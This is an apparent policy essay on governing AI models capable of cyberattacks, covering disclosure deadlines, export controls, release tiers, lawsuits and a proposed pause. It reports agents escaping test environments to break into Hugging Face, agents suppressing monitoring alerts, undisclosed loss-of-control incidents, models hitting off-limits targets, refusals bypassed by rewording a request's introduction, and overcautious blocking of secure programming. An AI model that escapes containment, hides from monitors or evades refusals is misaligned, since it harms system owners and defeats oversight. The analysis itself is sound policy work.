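Anthropic did not always publish on time. In June, VulnCheck counted ten flaws that had passed the 90-day deadline with no details published, and 168 more that would reach it within a month. In November, Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days for serious overdue flaws and said it would start publishing the unfixed ones in January 2027. Delay was probably kinder to maintainers with thousands of reports waiting, but maintainers have much less reason to meet a deadline if the finder regularly lets it pass. Anthropic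 could publish how many deadlines it has extended and why, without naming the software.

Hashes could also be useful in biology. A scientist could publish the hash of a document describing a sensitive discovery, to record the date of the discovery without revealing the method. But it would be much harder to decide when to release the document, because nobody could immunize everyone against a flu virus in the 90 days that software maintainers often get to patch a flaw.

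### Export controls on "intrusion software"

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, about 40 countries that coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, added controls related to "intrusion software". They were worried about companies selling spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents. The definition covered software that avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections, and then extracts or changes data or makes a program run instructions from outside.

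The controls covered the systems used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the "technology" needed to develop it, but not the software itself. In export law, technology includes know-how, so an email explaining how an exploit works could count. Information in the public domain was exempt, as it was in Fouchier's case. A researcher could therefore post an exploit publicly without a licence, but might need one to describe it privately to a company abroad. That would have discouraged private disclosure, which gives maintainers time to write a patch.

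The US Commerce Department proposed its version in May 2015. It would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, and the department would normally have refused one for products containing zero-day exploits. Most of the more than 200 comments it received were critical. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Companies with security teams in several countries feared that colleagues could no longer discuss a flaw freely, even during an attack. Researchers at hacking contests demonstrate new flaws, which the organisers then report to the software's makers. Later that year, HP withdrew its sponsorship of one such contest in Japan because of the legal uncertainty.

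The department dropped the proposal and in 2016 set out to renegotiate the international text. In December 2017, the Wassenaar countries agreed to exempt technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyberattack. They also narrowed the restriction on systems that operate intrusion software to those that command and control it. The US rule took effect in March 2022. It lets companies export most of the controlled products without applying for a licence, but restricts exports to government customers in countries such as China and Russia. The exception does not apply if the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the product to break into systems without permission.

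The first version failed because it described a technique, and defenders use the same techniques as attackers. The later version depends more on who receives the information and what they will do with it. It restricts fewer defenders but relies on exporters to know their customers. It also took more than eight years, during which other companies could keep selling spyware from countries with weaker enforcement.

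A ban on sharing software that trains or tests models on exploits could repeat the mistake. It might apply to the university researchers behind ExploitGym, or to a developer who sends a test to the UK's AI Security Institute. Anyone drafting such a ban should write the exemptions first and try them on real examples, including a vulnerability report to a foreign maintainer and a conversation between colleagues in two countries. The exemption for vulnerability reports would not work for model weights, because a report describes one flaw, while someone who receives weights to fix one program can use them to attack other programs.

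### Test results, methods and exercises

Developers can publish test scores with little risk. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had written working exploits for Firefox's JavaScript engine 181 times, compared with twice in several hundred attempts for Claude Opus 4.6. Defenders can see from these numbers that exploits are becoming easier to produce, and the numbers do not help anyone write one. The full transcripts might help someone write an exploit, so a developer could share them with vetted evaluators first and publish them after the vulnerabilities are patched.

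OpenAI has recently published less. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6.2 Cyber，瞄准网络安全市场* (2026), the company claimed unprecedented security capability for GPT-6.2 Cyber when it announced the model on 2 December, but included no test results. Customers with early access can run their own tests, but everyone else must rely on the company's claim until more details appear.

Training methods are closer to the methods section of the H5N1 papers because they could help someone reproduce the dangerous result. AI developers already keep most of them secret for commercial reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company is withholding a method to keep it from criminals or from competitors.

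Hacking exercises are the hardest to classify, because independent scientists can use published ones to check a company's scores, but other people can use them to train models. Researchers could publish a small sample with the scoring rules and keep the rest for evaluators who apply for access. The private exercises would also make a better test, because no model would have been trained on them.

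### Four ways to release a model

| Release | Who can use the hacking ability | Can the developer withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Selected organisations | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | The public can use the model, but safeguards limit cyber work | Yes |
| OpenAI's trusted access | Verified users, with more freedom at higher levels | Yes, for each account |
| Open weights | Anyone with enough computing power | No |

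Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It did not plan to release the model to the public. It wanted to develop safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs, and test them first on a less capable model.

Two months later, in June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. In practice, the partners' head start was longer than two months, because the public could use the new model but not most of its hacking ability. In October, Anthropic said in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that its public models still blocked most cyber work and that it was trying to reduce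 mistaken blocks on secure programming.

These safeguards can fail to stop attackers and can also frustrate people doing ordinary security work. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes two requests to search a company's cloud storage for passwords, copy the files and delete the logs. The requests differed only in their introductory words, but three leading models refused one and carried out the other. An attacker can change the introduction, while an honest defender may not know why the model refused. Public release with safeguards therefore gives weaker protection than the model's published refusal rates may suggest.

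Under trusted access, the developer checks users' identities and purposes and then relaxes the safeguards. In May 2026 OpenAI had three levels of access, which it illustrated with a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 would not write an exploit but offered to check whether a system was vulnerable. For a verified defender, the same model wrote the exploit and tested it on a practice server. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which only a few approved users could access, would also try the exploit on a live website the user named. OpenAI said it had trained this version mainly to refuse less, not to be better at hacking.

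The higher levels required stronger protection against stolen logins, because an approved account is valuable to a criminal. OpenAI said its safeguards for verified users still blocked stealing passwords, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems. Attacks on other people's systems can be difficult to block, since a model may be unable to tell who owns a website. The scheme depends on checking both who users are and what they are authorised to attack.

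*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that OpenAI later went beyond relaxing refusals and trained a model specifically for authorised vulnerability research and to stay within the targets a researcher has chosen. In a test with deliberately vulnerable systems placed around the real target, the model attacked something off limits in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. With safety instructions added, OpenAI saw no such attacks. These results matter after the Hugging Face break-in, but they measure whether the model obeys its user, and a malicious user with an approved account could choose an unauthorised target.

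OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Cyber to a small group within Daybreak Red, its access programme for offensive work such as penetration testing, and by default accepted requests only from approved networks. At the same time, it began opening the previous model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to all customers in the programme. Staged access has a clear advantage over a single decision to publish, because the company can delay access for the next group if it discovers misuse in the first.

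### Are open weights a kind of publication?

Supporters of open-weight models can appeal to the same values as scientists who publish their methods. When the weights are public, anyone can repeat the developer's tests, study how the model works and look for hidden faults. A hospital could run the model on its own computers without asking for permission or sending confidential code to an AI company. An outside scientist could keep a copy, so the evidence would not disappear when the developer retired the model.

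Publishing a model's weights gives people much more than publishing a paper does. Readers of Fouchier's paper still needed a laboratory, the starting virus and considerable skill, while anyone who downloads weights has the finished product and can rent computers to run it. Publishing the weights of a model that can write exploits is therefore closer to distributing the virus itself than to publishing the method for making it.

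Before publishing the weights, the developer could run the model on widely used software, report the flaws it finds and give maintainers a deadline to respond, as in vulnerability disclosure. This would remove some of the easiest targets. It would not help with flaws in later software or protect people who have not installed the patches, and a competitor might publish a similar model during the wait. Because a developer cannot take the weights back, it should publish them later than it offers online access to the same model.

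### Who gets access, and who can check the claims?

Restricted release favours organisations that are already large. Some of Anthropic's first partners, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security services, so early access could help them win customers from smaller rivals that Anthropic did not invite.

Starting with companies that maintain widely used software made sense because they can act on a report immediately. The case for starting with companies that mainly sell security is weaker, unless they share what they learn.

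Price also affects who can use the model. Anthropic planned to charge partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once their free credits ran out. The UK institute's longest attempts used 100 million tokens each, which would cost at least $2,500 at those prices before any discount. That is a much greater burden for a volunteer than for a bank.

Both companies have since widened access. Anthropic now takes applications for three levels of access. It has also introduced free scans for open-source projects, while acknowledging that it had not yet reduced cyber risk enough (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI has begun giving individual researchers early access to Astra for defensive work and, according to its *Daybreak* page, offers defenders $1 billion in credits. These programmes address part of the complaint about cost, but the companies still decide who qualifies.

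Outside scientists, by contrast, need to publish what they find. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that Anthropic at first planned to share its partners' findings itself, and that some people suspected its caution was partly marketing. In May, Anthropic allowed the partners to publish. Tech Brew quotes an Anthropic spokeswoman as saying that the partners had originally asked for the confidentiality agreements.

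Some evidence does not fit the suspicion of marketing. The UK institute tested the model's hacking ability, and the maintainer of radare2 confirmed hundreds of its findings. Both could contradict the company. But Anthropic chose who could test the model, and a scientist without access could not repeat their work. Secrecy can also exaggerate a danger as well as hide it. In the H5N1 dispute, people who had not read the papers argued about a virus that they wrongly believed had killed ferrets through the air.

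A developer could reserve some access for independent scientists, let them publish scores and criticism without its approval, and delay only the details of unpatched flaws. It could also keep each important model available to them for a year or two after retiring it, so that they could repeat one another's tests. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run large security projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also choose the scientists, so that a company couldn't give access only to people it expects to agree with it.

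## Would rules or a pause reach everyone who matters?

An independent body can choose who examines a company's models only if the company agrees or a law requires it. US officials can regulate most pathogen research more easily, because the scientists depend on federal grants and have to accept the conditions attached to them. The leading AI developers pay for their own training, so the government would need another way to bind them. Even then, a US rule might not reach developers abroad, people who have already downloaded a model, or governments that want to carry out cyberattacks.

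### The same gap in biology

The United States Government acknowledges in its July 2026 policy that only a new statute could extend the ban to all private research. A group of agencies is to explore laws or regulations for this, but the policy sets no deadline. In the meantime, funding agencies must send universities' reports on privately funded projects to the White House each year, so officials will learn about some research they have no power to prevent.

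A rule on synthetic DNA also fails to reach everyone. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy on companies that sell made-to-order DNA, which someone could use to build a dangerous virus. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, scientists with federal life-science funding will have to buy only from certified suppliers, which must check their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. For those it covers, even a machine that prints DNA inside a laboratory must refuse any job that an approved screening program has not authorised. But a private laboratory can still buy from an uncertified supplier.

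Suppliers with both kinds of customer may decide to screen everyone. Those that sell only to private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and they can undercut firms that do. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which campaigns to reduce nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to combine two bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that covers every supplier selling in the United States.

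Congress could also pass a law that leaves the gap open. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which Rand Paul and Gary Peters introduced, would create an independent nine-member board to review high-risk research. Five members would be scientists from outside the government, and no member could have worked for the government in the previous three years. This would answer the complaint that funding agencies judge their own projects. However, the bill as introduced has the board review "proposed Federal funding", so it would not give the board authority over private research.

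### What could replace a grant condition?

Congress could require a licence for certain training runs, whoever pays for them. The select agent rules already bind private laboratories this way because they rest on a statute. A licence could apply before training starts and come with inspections. But it would have to use one of the imperfect triggers for identifying risky runs, and a large company could handle the paperwork more easily than a small security firm. President Trump has mostly encouraged AI companies to police themselves (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*), but Democrats won back control of Congress in November and have stressed the need for regulation.

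Setting conditions on government purchases would require less new law. An agency could buy AI only from developers that let inspectors see their training records. Because a developer usually trains one model for all its customers, a condition on government sales could affect what everyone else gets, much as a DNA supplier might screen all its orders to keep its university customers. But the condition's influence depends on how much the developer wants the contract, and a firm that sells to banks or consumers could do without government business.

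Export controls apply when a company sends technology abroad, so they can slow a foreign developer but do not stop an American company from training a hacking model at home. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule did not cover open-weight models, and in May, two days before most companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind it. The United States has also restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, loosening and tightening the limits several times.

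Large training runs need many chips, which are easier to count than ideas. If each H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the hypothetical coding run, with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, would occupy 100,000 chips for almost three months. That would be hard to hide from the company that owns the data centre. The exploit run, with 10²⁴ operations, would need 1,000 chips for about a month and cost about $3 million at the price the Princeton researchers paid. A government could require cloud companies to identify customers who rent this much computing, as the Commerce Department proposed for foreign customers in 2024, but many of the reported runs would have nothing to do with hacking.

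Liability, by contrast, lets a court make a developer pay for harm even if no one approved or refused the training. The table compares how far each of these methods could reach.

| Method | US company | Foreign developer | Person with downloaded weights | US agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training licence | Yes, before training | Only if it trains in the US | In theory, but small runs are hard to detect | Only if Congress includes them |
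| Purchasing conditions | If it wants the contract | If it wants the contract | No | Yes, for what they buy |
| Export control | When it sends technology abroad | Through its supply of US chips | Not once the weights are public | Very little |
| Control of computing | Large runs | If it uses US chips or cloud services | Rarely | Only without an exemption |
| Liability | Usually after harm | If it has business or assets in the US | If the victim can identify them | Often protected from lawsuits |

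### California's case against OpenAI

California is testing in court whether AI developers can be held liable for how they train models. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco over the break-in at Hugging Face. Most of the models involved were experimental, so the case concerns how OpenAI develops models as well as what it tells the public. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" the safeguards it uses on public models when it trains and experiments with new ones.

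The state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by falsely assuring the public that it tested models under strict control. It also claims that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, which in California law means interfering with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and had missed or ignored signs that agents were getting out.

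California also accuses OpenAI of hiding the scale of the problem. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages. Other states have jointly demanded information about the July events, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

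OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had found. He also said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A court may consider escapes at other companies relevant, but they would not show that OpenAI took enough care.

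The case is at an early stage. Bonta was still explaining the filing in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). There has been no public sign of a ruling since.

If California wins, the size of the penalty will depend on what the court counts as a violation. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If the court treated 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the total would be $400,000, far less than outside estimates of what OpenAI spent on computing to investigate the break-in. If it counted every misled customer separately, the total could reach billions. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

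A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fine. A judge could, for example, require isolation, monitoring and outside inspection while the danger lasted. That would be close to a licence condition for one company, although the judge would have to write it without a specialist agency's help.

A lawsuit could also take years. In 2000, Santa Clara County in California sued companies that had made lead paint, and other local governments joined the case. The courts agreed that the companies had created a public nuisance by promoting the paint while knowing its dangers, but the companies didn't settle until 2019, for $305 million. A model trained this year would be long out of date by the end of such a case.

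A private lawsuit may settle whether OpenAI is responsible for what its agents do. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reported in September that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, had sued the company. The group argues that OpenAI is responsible, relying on a California law in force since January. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that under this law, someone who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

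The word "modified" could matter for open-weight models, because a person who retrains one may lose the same defence as the original developer. But the law removes only that defence, and the victim still has to find the person who retrained the model and prove the rest of the case.

Lawsuits could lead AI companies to publish less, on their lawyers' advice. California's complaint uses OpenAI's own reports against it, including one in October about agents that could suppress monitoring alerts. California's frontier AI law limits that risk by requiring developers to report serious incidents, but people already disagree about how well companies obey it. Fortune (2026) reported that in February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking that law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this, and state officials would not confirm or deny that they were investigating.

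### Developers in other countries

A US court or licensing agency has little power over a company that trains, sells and keeps its money elsewhere. It has more power over a foreign company that wants American customers, and the European Union uses access to its own market in the same way. Control over market access gives regulators little power over a developer that releases its model for free, because the developer has no sales to lose.

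China, where Z.ai and other leading open-weight developers work, has its own reasons to control AI. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, and that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

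These rules would not stop a Chinese company from training a model to hack. They might let officials delay the release of an unusually dangerous model, depending on what the final list covers and how easily open-source developers get licences. Existing releases are exempt, so the models people are already downloading would remain available.

The draft suggests that Chinese officials accept the idea of examining AI before it leaves the country, which gives the United States something to negotiate about. Under a modest agreement, both governments might test a model's hacking ability before anyone publishes its weights, and warn the maintainers of software it can attack. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinated the controls on intrusion software, would be a poor place for such talks because China does not belong to it.

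### How far behind are open-weight models?

In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight model was four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capability. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of task that the leading models can complete would have grown by a factor of about 1.8 over four months and 2.8 over seven. The best open-weight model would therefore be considerably weaker than the newest closed one.

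The lag also varies by task. GLM 5.3 could attack Firefox with the help of published fixes, but it might be much further behind at finding new flaws in hardened software. A single figure in months doesn't show this difference, and it doesn't cover unreleased models.

Once the weights are public, a government can order websites to stop hosting them but cannot delete private copies. An American ban on publishing weights might also face a constitutional challenge, since a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code. But weights are numbers that people can't read the way they read source code, so a court might treat them differently.

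Rules on closed models can still protect people during the lag. Criminals who could not use Mythos Preview in April had to wait for something comparable, and software companies could patch in the meantime. But a rule that assumes a two-year lead would be badly wrong. If the leading companies paused for six months and open-weight developers kept their pace, the pause would nearly eliminate a lag of four to seven months. The open-weight developers would probably slow down too, because they learn from the leaders' published methods and may train on answers from the leaders' models.

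### Governments that want to hack

Governments are also customers for offensive capability. According to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, the Pentagon announced agreements in May 2026 with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, that will let it use their AI models on classified systems, including top secret ones. The agreements alone do not show that the Pentagon uses the models to attack anyone.

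The evidence about the National Security Agency (NSA) is more direct but second-hand. Just Security cites reports from June that Anthropic was helping the agency use Mythos for offensive cyber operations. If the reports are right, the NSA has two roles that may conflict. Its director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model" under the June executive order, while its staff benefit from models that are better at hacking. This resembles the complaint that NIH, which wanted to fund the experiments, also decided which ones should go to outside reviewers.

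In a memorandum from the summer of 2026, the president also ordered a programme in which approved private companies would spy on and disrupt foreign cybercriminals under federal control. Officials are to assume that companies may target a criminal group unless intelligence agencies can clearly connect it to a foreign government. The memorandum forbids operations likely to kill or seriously injure people, but Just Security notes that it does not exclude AI agents. A participating company would have a lawful reason to train the kind of model that a pause was meant to stop.

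Under the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, nearly every country has promised never to develop biological weapons. The Soviet Union broke that promise on a huge scale, but scientists and inspectors can still appeal to it. No treaty bans cyberweapons, and many governments openly have units that use them.

A government's tools don't always stay secret either. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a Windows exploit widely attributed to the NSA. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier. In May, criminals used the exploit in WannaCry, ransomware that spread by itself to more than 200,000 computers and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. If a government had trained a model to produce such exploits, someone who stole it might get a supply of new ones instead of a fixed collection.

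A complete exemption for national security would therefore remove some of the riskiest training from review. The 2026 biology policy is better because it allows a faster review for work critical to national security but still requires one. Just Security suggests that firms in the new programme test their AI systems in secure cyber ranges, keep records that nobody can alter and attack only a narrow set of targets. It also suggests that senior officials certify each system and explain their decision to committees of Congress. Reviewers with security clearances could apply the same requirements to government training without making the targets public.

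### The case for a pause on cyber training

The public campaigns for a pause mostly ask for more than a pause in cyber training. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI and two other groups asked a California court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new advanced models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the groups use the same Unfair Competition Law as Bonta, and the practices they call unlawful include building AI that improves itself. No court had ruled by the next day. Some heads of AI companies have also supported slowing down, Swenson reports, to let safety measures catch up, and their proposals are not limited to cyber training either.

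There are separate arguments for pausing only offensive cyber training. This would leave translation, medicine and most programming untouched, so society would lose far less than if every new model were stopped. It would also stop training that may help attackers more than defenders, who can often fix a flaw without writing an exploit for it.

The July break-in is another reason to wait. A company that cannot yet keep its agents inside a test environment has a weak case for training them to be better at breaking into systems. Developers could use a pause to build stronger test environments and let outsiders inspect them. OpenAI has already shown that a company can stop a large training run for safety reasons and restart it.

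### The case against

Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to train offensive agents, which is the opposite of a pause. Their main reason is that careful developers cannot stop others by holding back, an argument Uren and Anthropic also make.

This argument is strong against a long pause in one country but weaker against a short one, because closed models still have a lead. Careful companies would also lose less than the argument implies, since they could keep using their existing models to find and fix flaws.

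A pause could also stop useful safety training, such as OpenAI's work on keeping GPT-6 Cyber within its authorised targets. If officials banned all training that involved hacking exercises, developers might be left with models that could already attack but had less practice in attacking only authorised targets. The rule would need an exception for this safety training, and an inspector would have to check that the exempted exercises did not also teach models new ways to break in.

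Pauses are also hard to end on time. The US pauses in pathogen research ran well past their planned dates and halted some projects that posed little danger. A cyber pause would need a fixed end date and published conditions for resuming, or it could become an indefinite ban that nobody had properly considered.

### Is a delay of a few months worth having?

A delay helps only if people use it to fix flaws, and figures from Project Glasswing give a rough idea of how many they might fix. Between May and November 2026, Anthropic learned each month of patches for about 100 of the open-source flaws it had reported. At that rate, six more months would bring about 600 patches. Anthropic was also adding about 650 new reports a month, and even without those, the 4,458 reports with no known patch would take almost four years to clear.

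The real backlog is probably smaller, but these numbers still suggest that time alone would do little for volunteer projects. If governments or AI companies paid maintainers during the same six months, and the rate of patching tripled, maintainers could fix about 1,800 flaws. Those fixes would do more good if Anthropic reported the most dangerous flaws first.

A shorter delay could help companies with paid staff. Mozilla typically ships a fix within three weeks of publishing it, so a month's delay in the spread of exploit-writing models could protect many Firefox users. Hospitals would need longer. When WannaCry struck, many organisations had not installed a patch that Microsoft had released two months earlier.

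A delay of some months therefore seems worthwhile if it comes with money for maintainers and help for organisations that patch slowly. Officials could set a target, such as patching 80% of the serious flaws that maintainers have confirmed in important open-source software, and publish progress each month. If the figure hardly improved, there would be little reason to extend the pause.

### What would a narrow pause leave out?

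A pause on models built for security work would have stopped GPT-6 Cyber, but probably not Mythos Preview or Astra, which are general models. Those two changed what AI can do in an attack more than any security version OpenAI had released before them.

Exempting every general coding model would also make the rule easy to evade. A developer could move its hacking exercises into a large training run on programming and call the result a coding assistant.

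The pause would cover more if it applied to training exercises instead of finished models. Developers could keep training general models, but no run could reward working exploits in more than some small share of its exercises. Mowshowitz blamed Claude Opus 5's weaker hacking partly on the training Anthropic had left out, which is a little evidence that this limit would make a difference. Mythos Preview is evidence against it, because Anthropic says the model gained its ability without explicit hacking training.

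So such a pause would probably slow the growth of models' hacking skill without stopping it. Nobody knows by how much, but developers could measure the difference by training small models with and without exploit rewards. If the difference were small, a pause that spared general coding models would mainly inconvenience security firms. If it were large, removing those rewards for six months might give defenders meaningful extra time with only modest disruption to everyone else.
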